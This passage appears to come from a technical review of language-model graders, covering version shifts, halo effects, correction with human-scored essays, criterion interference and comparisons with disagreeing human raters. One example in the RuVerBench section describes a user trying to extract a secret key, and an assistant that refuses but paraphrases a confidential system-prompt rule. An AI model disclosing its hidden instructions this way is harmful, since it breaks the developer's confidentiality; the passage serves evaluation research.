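All the models ran on one hosted platform, where the software behind a model's name can change, so the shifts could come partly from the platform rather than the models. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by using open models with frozen weights to score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of specially chosen proposals, but the difference was much smaller and statistically uncertain on a broader set. New weights alone can therefore change severity, and newer versions aren't always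 harsher.

A third change, from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, was worse. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one. No correction can recover differences between proposals with the same score. Zhang and Yang recommend withholding a grader like this, rescoring everything when a new version ranks the items differently, and applying a correction only when the average alone has moved.

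A developer can detect a shift by having each new version of the grader mark the same set of human-scored essays. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that any change in the results must come from the grader, because the essays and their human scores never change. In the audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the 19-point shift reliably took about 100 essays.

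### Residual halo

A grader shows halo if a general impression of an essay affects its scores on separate criteria. A high correlation between the scores for grammar and argument doesn't prove halo, because good writers often do well on both. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* points out that halo and real links between skills can produce the same pattern. The audit therefore measures residual halo, the correlation that remains after the rater model has accounted for each essay's overall quality.

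The first step is to fit the model and calculate the score it expects from a particular grader for each essay and criterion. The next is to subtract the expected score from the actual one. The difference is called the residual. Here is an invented example with one grader and four essays:

| Essay | Grammar: expected | Grammar: given | Residual | Argument: expected | Argument: given | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
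| 1 | 128 | 160 | +32 | 136 | 160 | +24 |
| 2 | 112 | 80 | −32 | 104 | 80 | −24 |
| 3 | 152 | 160 | +8 | 144 | 160 | +16 |
| 4 | 88 | 80 | −8 | 96 | 80 | −16 |

When this grader is more generous than expected on grammar, it is also more generous than expected on argument. The correlation between the residuals for the two criteria is 0.94. The five ENEM criteria form ten such pairs, and residual halo is the average of their correlations.

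The measure captures more than halo, because the model gives each essay only a single number for overall quality. If a student writes beautifully but argues badly, the scores on both language criteria will be higher than the model predicts, and those residuals will correlate even if the grader judged each criterion correctly.

### Why the comparison with people reversed

The researcher predicted that the graders' residual halo would exceed that of trained raters by more than 0.10. The graders averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays and the trained raters averaged 0.15 on two English assignments, which at first seemed to support the prediction. The trained raters' values were near zero on one assignment and about 0.26 on the other.

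However, this compares graders on one set of criteria with people on another. The researcher later had the graders score the same English criteria as the raters, which took another 7,700 requests, and fitted one model per assignment to the graders and raters together. The direction reversed:

| English assignment | Graders: median (range) | The two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
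| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On each assignment, no grader showed more halo than the rater with the higher figure. But the second comparison also has a problem. Adding the graders to the model raised the raters' figures from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, although nothing else had changed, including the raters' scores.

This probably happened because the model estimates an essay's quality from all its scores. With only the raters' scores, the estimate follows their impressions closely and leaves small residuals. When the graders greatly outnumber the raters, the estimate mostly follows the graders' scores. If a rater then likes an essay more than the graders do, the rater's residuals will be positive on every criterion, which looks like halo. The joint model may therefore exaggerate the raters' halo relative to the graders'.

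The researcher ran this check only after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved. The evidence doesn't show that language models have more halo than trained people, and it is too weak to show that they have less.

Whatever the comparison with people, scoring the criteria separately reduced the graders' halo. The researcher had six of the cheaper models score 125 Portuguese essays with one call per criterion instead of one call for all five. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This fits Huynh and colleagues' finding that separate requests usually agreed better with human scores. Lower halo doesn't guarantee better scores, though, since a grader that scored every criterion at random would have no halo at all. (The next section covers interference between criteria.)

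### Repeated scoring

Averaging several calls made the scores more stable, but most of them were stable already. The researcher measured this with a dependability coefficient:

φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + variance between repeated calls / k)

It approaches 1 when scores vary much more between essays than across repeated scorings of the same essay. Nine graders reached 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. The formula leaves out severity and any persistent disagreement with human raters about particular essays.

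Averaging more calls can leave a grader's error almost unchanged. With three calls averaged, Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical error was 243 points, or 59,049 when squared. Its severity of 189 points accounts for 35,721 of this, or 60%. Random variation between calls, if it matches the average for all 12 graders, accounts for about 626, or 1%. Averaging an unlimited number of calls would therefore reduce the error only to about 242 points, while removing the severity would reduce it to about 153.

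Even the best graders were usually less accurate than a second trained rater. On three of the four English assignments, every grader's error against the human scores was larger than the typical difference between the two raters. On the fourth, the long narratives, Qwen3 32B's error was slightly smaller than that difference, at 2.63 points compared with 2.74.

### What human-scored essays can correct

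Human scores can also correct a grader's results afterwards, as in Maia Polo and colleagues' trial. For the Portuguese essays, the researcher compared three corrections by fitting each to 100 essays and testing it on 400 others, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

| Correction | Average typical error of the 12 graders |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Add the same number of points to every score | 160 |
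| Adjust the scores along a straight line | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of human scores | 178 |

The first and simplest correction is to add a constant to all of a grader's scores. If the grader averages 148 points below people on the sample, the developer adds 148. A sample of ten essays reduced the error to 167 points, and 30 essays reduced it to 162. More essays help less and less because the estimated offset is soon accurate enough. Individual scores still miss by about 160 points after the adjustment, so the standard error of the offset is 160/√10, or 51 points, with ten essays and 16 points with 100. With ten essays, combining the two errors gives √(160² + 51²) = 168 points, close to the observed 167.

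The remaining error comes mostly from disagreement about which essays are better, and that limits any correction of this kind. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points. If the correlation between a grader and the human scores is r, the best straight-line correction leaves a typical error of

180 × √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.52, the smallest error a straight-line correction can achieve is 154 points, so the one in the table is already about as good as it can be. Reducing the error to 100 points would require a grader with a correlation of about 0.83.

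The same reasoning helps explain why matching the whole distribution did worse. It widens the spread of the grader's scores to match that of the human scores, which makes the error bigger when the grader has ranked an essay wrongly. With r = 0.52, the expected error is 180 × √(2 × 0.48), or 176, close to the 178 in the table. The result would probably have been almost as bad with many more essays, although the researcher attributes it to overfitting.

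Corsi and colleagues found a similar trade-off with university marks. Adding 3.9 marks to every score from Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 marks. Stretching the marks to match the human spread increased the error to 7.6 but raised weighted kappa from 0.46 to 0.49. Leaving the marks compressed is therefore better for minimizing average error, though the wider spread may be preferable for identifying the best students.

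### Passing and failing

The researcher also tested a pass mark of 600 points with Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper graders. Before correction, 56% of all the essays passed under the human score but failed under Nova Lite's, and 1% did the reverse. After a mean correction based on 100 essays, Nova Lite still misclassified 26% of the essays, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%.

Grader error explains only part of the 26%. Each essay has only one human score, and a second person might have disagreed about many of those near the pass mark. The pass mark of 600 is also the most common total in the full collection, according to Marinho and colleagues. The 13% of essays with that total would all fail if they dropped a single level on one criterion, so a different pass mark might give a lower figure.

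Still, the English essays suggest that the graders are much worse than people at such decisions. The pass mark on the first assignment was 4 out of 6. Measured against the second rater's scores, the uncorrected graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of the essays, while the first rater wrongly failed 4%.

A developer needs more human scores to detect an offset that is small relative to the scatter. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, five essays were often enough to show that a model scored grammar too low. One model's average offset of 0.05 points on a 6-point scale, which hardly needs correcting, took up to 1,460 essays to detect.

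A more elaborate correction can raise agreement with human raters by copying a habit that isn't in the rubric, such as giving longer essays higher scores. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* compared corrections fitted to 100 human-scored essays. A correction based on the average score of the three best models reached a weighted kappa of 0.621, while one based only on essay length reached 0.688. Combining the two gave 0.758, about as high as the agreement between human raters. A school that used the combined version would reward students for writing more, so the paper recommends using length as a benchmark but not as a basis for important decisions.

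### The range of the scale

The range of the scale can also affect how closely model graders match people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so all three scales allowed equally fine scoring. The items came from six benchmarks and included summaries, chatbot answers and possibly toxic statements.

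They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls when one side consistently gives lower scores. They also calculated the average error as a share of the scoring scale.

| Scale | Agreement between the models' average and the students' average | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but not by much. The students also agreed with one another slightly less on 0–10 than on the other scales, so the models may not be the only reason for the lower figure. The best range also varied by task: it was 0–10 for chatbot answers from MT-Bench (0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5) and 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each comparison used only 25 items, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

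The choice of model affected agreement more than the choice of score range did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for the small model Mistral 7B. A 0–5 scale is a reasonable default for a new rubric, but this evidence is too weak to justify replacing a scale that human raters already know how to use. The ENEM criteria are already close to a 0–5 scale, since steps of 40 points from 0 to 200 give six levels.

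Changing the scoring range can also change how a model judges. When Li and colleagues converted all the scores to a common scale, the same model's scores on the three ranges agreed almost perfectly for toxic statements (0.95 on average) but much less for MT-Bench answers (0.74). A developer who changes the range therefore can't rely on converting the old severity correction to the new numbers, and should have the grader mark the human-scored sample again.

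## Grading several criteria at once: confused criteria and interference

In the essay audit, scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the graders' residual halo. Separate calls keep the other criteria in a prompt from affecting a verdict, but they can't fix a criterion that combines two qualities or stop a grader from judging the wrong quality.

### One summary and three mistakes

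*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a short chat summary as an example. In the summary, Josh wants to buy a tablet but can't choose a brand, Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple, and Josh will call Brian after work. One version has correct facts in a sensible order but contains misspellings such as "wantts" and "kno".

Suppose a rubric has a single criterion, "accurate and well written", and a summary meets only half of it. The developer then has to split the criterion into one for accuracy and one for writing quality.

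Suppose a grader is asked to score a summary only on coherence, meaning whether the sentences are in a logical order and connect well. The summary deserves a 5, but the grader gives it a 4 because of spelling errors. This is confusion between criteria, and it can happen even when coherence is the only criterion in the prompt.

Interference depends on which other criteria are in the prompt. A grader might give the summary a 5 for coherence when asked about nothing else, but a 4 when the same prompt also asks about spelling. A developer who sees a 4 from the combined prompt can't tell whether confusion or interference caused it. If the grader still gives a 4 when asked about coherence alone, the other criteria didn't cause it.

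### Damaging one quality and checking the others

Hu and colleagues first noticed possible confusion between criteria on SummEval, the set of news summaries that Han and Kim later used. GPT-3.5's scores for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency correlated with each other more strongly than the experts' scores did. This is only weak evidence of confusion, partly because GPT-3.5's scores were averaged over 20 calls, and averaging usually strengthens correlations.

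For a better test, the researchers took 1,000 well-written texts and made 18 damaged versions of each, each meant to harm a particular quality. The graders scored the texts from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, one criterion at a time. A grader that separates the criteria should lower its score only for the damaged quality and broader criteria that include it, such as overall quality. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell.

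| Damage | Grammar | Coherence | No contradictions of the source | No unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Added details that the source doesn't support | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Spelling mistakes mainly lowered the grammar score, as they should, but they also lowered the coherence score by more than a point. Conflicting facts lowered the grammar score by an average of 2.78 points, even though the definition of grammar excluded content and meaning. In the tablet example, the damaged summary states in correct English that Brian considers Apple the best brand. GPT-3.5 also overlooked real faults, barely changing the coherence score when the sentences were in the wrong order.

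The experiment works only if damaging one quality of a text leaves the others intact. Forty people compared damaged texts with the originals, and when they had detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases. This is a limited check because they saw versions of only four source texts. Still, a false statement about Apple seems unlikely to count as a grammatical error.

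Telling the grader to rely only on the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Giving it more detailed definitions or having it check its own verdict made little difference to the confusion. Scores fell in a similar way even when the prompt contained no criterion. The researchers concluded that the models have a default way of judging text that the instructions don't fully override.

GPT-4 detected the intended damage more reliably than GPT-3.5 but was worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged. Both were 2023 versions, so these results don't show how much a current grader confuses criteria. A developer can easily repeat the test because it needs no human scores, only good texts with a known fault added.

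### Overall verdicts that the criteria don't explain

If a grader scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, the scores should help explain the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions. In one call, each grader compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then decided which was better overall.

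For each grader, the researchers fitted the formula

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error

They also tried a version with squared scores and products of scores, which can capture some interactions between criteria. The better version's R² is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the criterion scores explain.

| Grader | Unexplained variation in the overall verdict |
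|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The prompt in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) told graders to decide how much each criterion should matter for the particular task. The paper therefore goes too far when it attributes the part of their verdicts that a fixed-weight formula doesn't explain to influences outside the rubric. Suppose answer A is more correct and answer B has better style, both on a tax question and on a request for a poem. A grader following the prompt could reasonably prefer A for the tax question and B for the poem. A formula with fixed weights can't explain both verdicts, because the criterion scores are the same each time.

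Missing scores may also have affected the results. The software couldn't extract about 13% to 17% of the scores from DeepSeek-R1-32B run without reasoning, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o mini. Still, all the graders had the same instructions, so a difference as large as 26% against 90% is a good reason to distrust DeepSeek's overall verdicts, though it doesn't show what those verdicts were based on.

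### Good answers are often good in several ways

The rank correlation between scores also exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of the five criteria, so the scores reflected roughly one factor. Feuer and colleagues concluded that the graders couldn't meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

As with the halo effect, the correlations alone prove little, because good answers tend to be correct, complete and well written at the same time. The chatbots in this comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125M would do badly on nearly everything, so even a perfect grader's scores would correlate strongly across the criteria.

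The range of chatbots can matter a great deal. Suppose each chatbot's score on a criterion is its general ability plus an independent part that is specific to that criterion. The correlation between two criteria is then

r = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_s²)

where σ_g is the standard deviation of general ability and σ_s that of the specific part. If σ_g is 2 and σ_s is 0.5, the correlation is 4/4.25, or 0.94. If the developer compares only chatbots of similar ability, so that σ_g is also 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.50, although the grader is exactly the same.

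The rubric could also raise the correlations. Its definition of correctness includes factual accuracy, freedom from typos, and following instructions about style and formatting. According to the rubric, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. The prompt then includes an instruction not to mix criteria, but a grader that followed these definitions would have to mix them to some extent.

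Feuer and colleagues also had graders score correctness, conciseness and style in separate calls. The scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed largely the same, so interference can't explain most of the ranking. The rankings on different criteria could still be similar because the graders confuse the criteria or because the better chatbots really are better on all three.

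A developer can distinguish these two explanations by using answers that are good on one criterion and poor on another, such as one that is correct but rambling. Hu and colleagues' damaged texts are of this kind, so they are better evidence of confusion than a high correlation is. Human scores for each criterion on the same answers would also help.

### Four tests for interference

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study from August, avoids the problem of correlated qualities. It keeps the answer and the criterion fixed and changes only the rest of the list. The verdict on that criterion shouldn't change. The study describes four tests:

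- Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion by itself with the verdict on the same criterion in the full list.
- Subsetting compares verdicts from a short list with those from a longer list that contains it.
- Reordering puts the same criteria in a different order.
- The last test adds unrelated criteria from other conversations.

The graders were four fairly small open models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. When Qwen3-32B graded HealthBench's medical conversations on each criterion separately and then on all of them together, its verdicts matched on every criterion for only 36% of the samples. When the researchers repeated an evaluation with different random seeds, each model agreed with itself at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference.

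The 36% figure makes the problem look larger than it is for any one criterion, because separate and joint verdicts matched on 88.7% of individual criteria. If a conversation has nine criteria and each has an independent 88.7% chance of matching, all nine will match 34% of the time. The 36% is also imprecise, since it represents 18 of the 50 conversations in the test set and has a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 50%.

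The table shows three of the tests for Qwen3-32B. ResearchQA contains scientific questions with up to eight criteria each, and the grader scores each criterion on a five-point scale.

| Change to the list | HealthBench, same verdict on a criterion | HealthBench, same verdict on every criterion | ResearchQA, same score on a criterion | ResearchQA, same score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
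| From one criterion to the full list | 88.7% | 36% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Different order | 90.0% | 42% | 74.0% | 22% |
| Unrelated criteria added | 89.2% | 42% | 72.6% | 20% |

All three changes had similar effects, perhaps because many of the verdicts were close calls that almost any change to the prompt would flip. A control with a harmless change, such as rewording the general instructions, would show how much of the effect comes from the other criteria.

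Longer lists of criteria had a clearer effect on ResearchQA than on HealthBench. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B's average difference between separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, its separate and joint verdicts matched on 88% to 90% of criteria, whether the list contained two, four or eight.

A total score can hide interference. In one example, a chatbot was asked for the term for managing ethical issues through policies and programs, and it answered "business ethics management" without citing a source. When Qwen3-14B graded each criterion in a separate call, it gave the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. When it graded all three in one call, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, but a developer deciding whether the chatbot needed better facts could have reached a different conclusion depending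 on the method.

### Training a grader to match its separate verdicts

The August study also tests a remedy called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), which uses no human labels. The model evaluates all the criteria together, writing an analysis and a verdict for each. A slowly updated copy of the model then processes each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. Training moves the model's word probabilities toward those of the copy, so that its analysis of one criterion depends less on the others. During training, the researchers also shuffled the criteria and sometimes added unrelated ones.

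For Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, it raised the share of samples with the same score on every criterion from 22% to 59%. It didn't help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where that share stayed at 36% and agreement on individual criteria went from 88.7% to 88.1%.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. If a grader confuses spelling with coherence in separate calls, SARA trains it to make the same mistake in joint calls.

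The study's comparison with GPT-4.1 shows that a grader can become more consistent while agreeing less with a reference. Training raised Qwen3-8B's consistency on HealthBench from 81.9% to 87.4% of criteria, but the agreement of its joint verdicts with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. For the other three models, this agreement rose by between 0.4 and 2.9 percentage points. With 50 test conversations, some of these changes could be chance, and GPT-4.1 can't replace human raters as a reference.

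### Accuracy on well-separated criteria

Grading each criterion in a separate call may solve interference and still produce wrong verdicts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with clear criteria. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 human-labelled verdicts, 1,615 on research reports written by AI systems and 843 on records of AI agents working on software. The researchers first removed criteria that were ambiguous or subjective, or that combined several independent conditions.

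Two groups of people labelled everything independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the verdicts (kappa 0.808), and the researchers settled the rest by checking the evidence again. The graders then judged one criterion per call. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| | Research reports | Agentic coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
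| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best graders came close to the human averages, so strong models can judge clear criteria quite well. On coding, though, the human average combines 94.8% for the hired annotators with 86.2% for the researchers' internal group, and GPT-5.4 falls between them. The comparison also favors people, because the final labels came from these two groups. If both groups made the same mistake, it would count as correct, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

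Llama 3.1 8B, which was barely better than guessing on the research reports, is also one of the models in the interference study. That study used the models' own separate verdicts as the standard for training. The two studies use different tasks, and RuVerBench's texts are much longer, but the result shows why a developer should check separate verdicts before using them as a standard.

The graders' mistakes often involved changing the requirement, either by accepting partial evidence as enough or by adding conditions that weren't in the criterion. In one example based on a real case, a user asks a coding assistant to reveal a secret key. The assistant refuses but cites a confidential rule from its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The criterion forbids quoting or paraphrasing those instructions, but the grader passed the answer because the assistant had protected the key.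 The grader judged whether the refusal was right instead of whether the assistant had disclosed the rule. This looks like confusion between criteria, even though the grader's prompt contained only one.

The three strongest graders made fairly different mistakes. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study of decision models, by contrast, other models usually repeated Jev's most confident errors. RuVerBench's clearer criteria may have removed one source of shared mistakes. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Rao and Callison-Burch selected confident errors, which are more likely to be shared.

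### When separate calls are worth the cost

Separate calls are most useful when the evidence is long and scattered. Peng and colleagues tested six models on a fifth of RuVerBench, comparing calls that graded one criterion with calls that graded several. On research reports, accuracy changed only slightly, and in both directions. On coding, all six models became less accurate with four or five criteria per call, often by at least ten percentage points. The size of each loss is uncertain because this subset contains only about 170 coding verdicts.

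The coding records average 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for the reports. A grader may have to look through dozens of actions to check whether an agent always used a tool correctly. A grader checking five such requirements in one call has to keep track of five sets of evidence.

Checking each criterion in a separate call is expensive because every call processes the whole record again. For an average coding record, checking ten criteria this way takes 494,000 tokens instead of 49,400. With three graders, the number of calls rises from three to 30. Rao and Callison-Burch run the calls in parallel to save time and reduce the cost with prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of repeated text. Caching usually requires the repeated text to come first, so the developer should put the record before the criterion.

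A grader given only one criterion also can't tell how it relates to the others. Criteria often overlap in practice, although Chen and colleagues define them as mutually independent units in their survey of rubrics. Suppose one criterion requires a coding agent to run the tests and another requires it to report the results accurately. If the agent never runs the tests, a grader given only the second criterion might fail it on that one too, so the agent loses points twice for one omission. A grader given both might deduct points only under the first.

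Seeing the other criteria may help a grader, though the evidence is weak. Before training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of criteria, compared with 72.9% for its separate verdicts. Llama's joint verdicts were also slightly closer to GPT-4.1's, but the two larger Qwen models agreed with it slightly more when they graded each criterion in a separate call. The study's measure of interference counts every changed verdict, whether the change was helpful or harmful.

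Developers can often grade related criteria in separate calls by writing the relationship into one of them. In the testing example, the second criterion could read "If the agent ran no tests, answer not applicable." When the relationship is too complicated to write down, they can grade the two criteria together and the rest separately. Short lists seem to cause less interference on some tasks. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores matched on 83.7% of criteria when the prompt contained two criteria and 76.0% when it contained eight.

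## Code summaries and commit messages on which the human raters disagreed

On RuVerBench, the best graders came close to the human raters, but only after the researchers had removed ambiguous and subjective criteria. Developers often need subjective criteria, and people disagree about many of the items scored on them. On those items, a grader can appear to outperform people. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (November 2026), Junda He and colleagues used three sets of human ratings from software engineering and found that the way researchers compare graders with people can make a grader look better even when it isn't.

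### Three benchmarks regrouped by agreement

The researchers reused published ratings, along with the scores from whichever grader had done best in each original study.

| Benchmark | Items | Raters per item | Scale | Original grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 1,163 | 3 | 1–5 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | 0–4 | GPT-4 |
| Code readability | 124 | 9 | 1–5 | Mistral Large |

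Code summaries describe what a piece of code does, and raters scored their content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. A commit message is the note a developer attaches to a code change. The commit messages here come from *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025), in which six experienced developers scored how accurately each message captured the change ("What") and how well it explained why the change was made ("Why"). The readability raters were computer science students.

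The researchers sorted the items into groups with high, partial and low agreement. A commit message is in the high group if all six scores are the same, in the partial group if the highest and lowest differ by one point, and in the low group if they differ by two or more. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the raters, with each group's share of the items in brackets.

| | All items | High | Partial | Low |
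|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, What | 0.57 | 1.00 (8.5%) | 0.76 (46.5%) | 0.24 (45.0%) |
| Commit messages, Why | 0.69 | 1.00 (21.2%) | 0.83 (28.8%) | 0.40 (50.0%) |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.35 (48%) | 0.12 (45%) | −0.02 (7%) |

On half of the commit messages, two developers were at least two points apart on a five-level scale, even though the alpha of 0.69 seems fairly high. The low-agreement group was much smaller for code summaries, at 3% to 12% of the items, depending on the criterion and programming language. These shares aren't comparable across benchmarks, because the researchers needed a different rule for each panel size. With six raters, one outlier is enough to put a message in the low-agreement group.

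### A single rating is harder to match than a median

In the original commit-message study, GPT-4's scores correlated with the volunteers' average about as well as one volunteer's scores correlated with another's. The researchers took this to mean that GPT-4 performed comparably to people. But an average is easier to correlate with than a single volunteer's scores, so the comparison favored GPT-4. Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out one rater at a time.

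Suppose six volunteers score a message 1, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 on "Why", and the grader gives it a 2. The grader is one point away from the median of 3, while the 15 pairs of volunteers differ by 1.2 points on average. By this comparison, the grader agrees with the volunteers better than they agree with each other.

A fairer comparison holds out each volunteer in turn and measures the distance to the median of the other five:

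| Who gave the score | Score | Median of five volunteers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One volunteer | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Three volunteers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two volunteers | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The grader | 2 | 3, whichever five | 1 |

The volunteers' average distance from the median is now 4/6, or 0.67, so the grader is further from it than a typical volunteer. Treating the grader as a seventh rater and comparing ratings without the median gives the same result. The grader differs from the volunteers by 1.33 points on average, while the volunteers differ from one another by 1.2.

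The study makes these comparisons using alpha over many items instead of average distances. Its comparisons are also slightly uneven, because the grader is compared with the median of all six volunteers and each volunteer with the median of only five.

### Disputed items make any grader look better

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues had already proposed, in *Beyond correlation* (2024), grouping items by how much the human raters agreed. In MNLI, one of the datasets they used, people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Over all items, the alpha between Claude 3 Sonnet and the human majority was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.70 among the people. On items where all the people agreed, alpha was 0.83 between the model and the majority and 1.00 among the people. On the most disputed items, it was 0.37 between the model and the majority and 0.04 among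 the people.

Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that even random labels can look good on disputed items. If two people give an item different labels, a random third label will agree with them at least as much as they agree with each other.

Holding out a rater doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a summary deserves a 3, but each rater gives it a 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. A researcher collects three ratings for each of many such summaries and calls a summary disputed if all three differ. On the disputed summaries, each rating differs from the median of the other two by 1.0 points on average, while a rating from an equally unreliable fourth rater differs from the median of the three by only 0.67 on average. Over all the summaries, the two averages are almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.84.

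The fourth rater seems better only because the researcher chose the summaries on which the other three happened to disagree. A language-model grader is in the same position, because its scores aren't used to decide which items are disputed.

He's team used two controls to detect this effect. In the split-panel control, three of the six volunteers determined which commit messages were disputed, and the other three provided both the label for the grader and the human baseline. The team averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. This control needs at least six raters, so the team used a human-only control for the code summaries. One rater took the grader's place, and the other two determined which summaries were disputed. If that rater also seems to beat the others, a similar lead for a language model isn't evidence of better judgment.

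### What happened to the graders' apparent leads

The largest apparent leads were on disputed items for two criteria. The figures are again alphas.

| Disputed items | Grader and median | Raters with one another | Held-out rater and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 commit messages, Why | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 23 Java summaries, content adequacy | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 68 Python summaries, content adequacy | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

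On the commit messages, most of GPT-4's lead disappeared when the held-out volunteers were also compared with a median. The remaining 0.06 wasn't statistically significant, and the split-panel control reduced it to 0.03. As an additional rater, GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07, but that comparison still uses the volunteers' disagreement to select the messages.

Over all 400 messages, though, GPT-4 graded "Why" nearly as well as a held-out volunteer, with an alpha of 0.75 compared with 0.78. It did much worse than the volunteer on "What", with 0.41 compared with 0.65.

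On the code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead stayed at 0.43 in both languages in the held-out comparison, because a median of only two ratings removes little noise. In the human-only control, a person in the grader's place led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led the same two raters on the same summaries by only 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's lead is therefore not evidence that it is superhuman, since ordinary raters had larger leads in the same test.

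For readability, Mistral Large also had a higher alpha (0.28) than the students had among themselves (0.23), but a held-out student reached 0.40. With only 124 pieces of code, the difference between 0.28 and 0.40 could be chance.

With these controls, there is no longer evidence that graders are better than people on disputed items. The results don't show that graders are worse, either, and the 23 Java summaries are too few to tell.

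### Three newer models

The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with the original prompts. The table shows agreement with the median for six of the nine comparisons.

| | Held-out rater | Original grader | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content adequacy | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries, content adequacy | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
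| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Commit messages, What | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages, Why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three were better than GPT-4 on "What" and worse on "Why". None beat the original grader in more than four of the nine comparisons, and all three were significantly below the held-out rater in every row of the table. Two methods that combine several calls to GPT-5.4 mini weren't consistently better either.

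The comparison somewhat favors the older graders. The original studies chose them as the best of several candidates on these same items, so luck probably raised their figures, and their prompts may not suit newer models. Some of the low figures, such as GPT-5.5's for conciseness, might also arise because the model graded more harshly than the raters, but the study doesn't report how far each model's average was from theirs.

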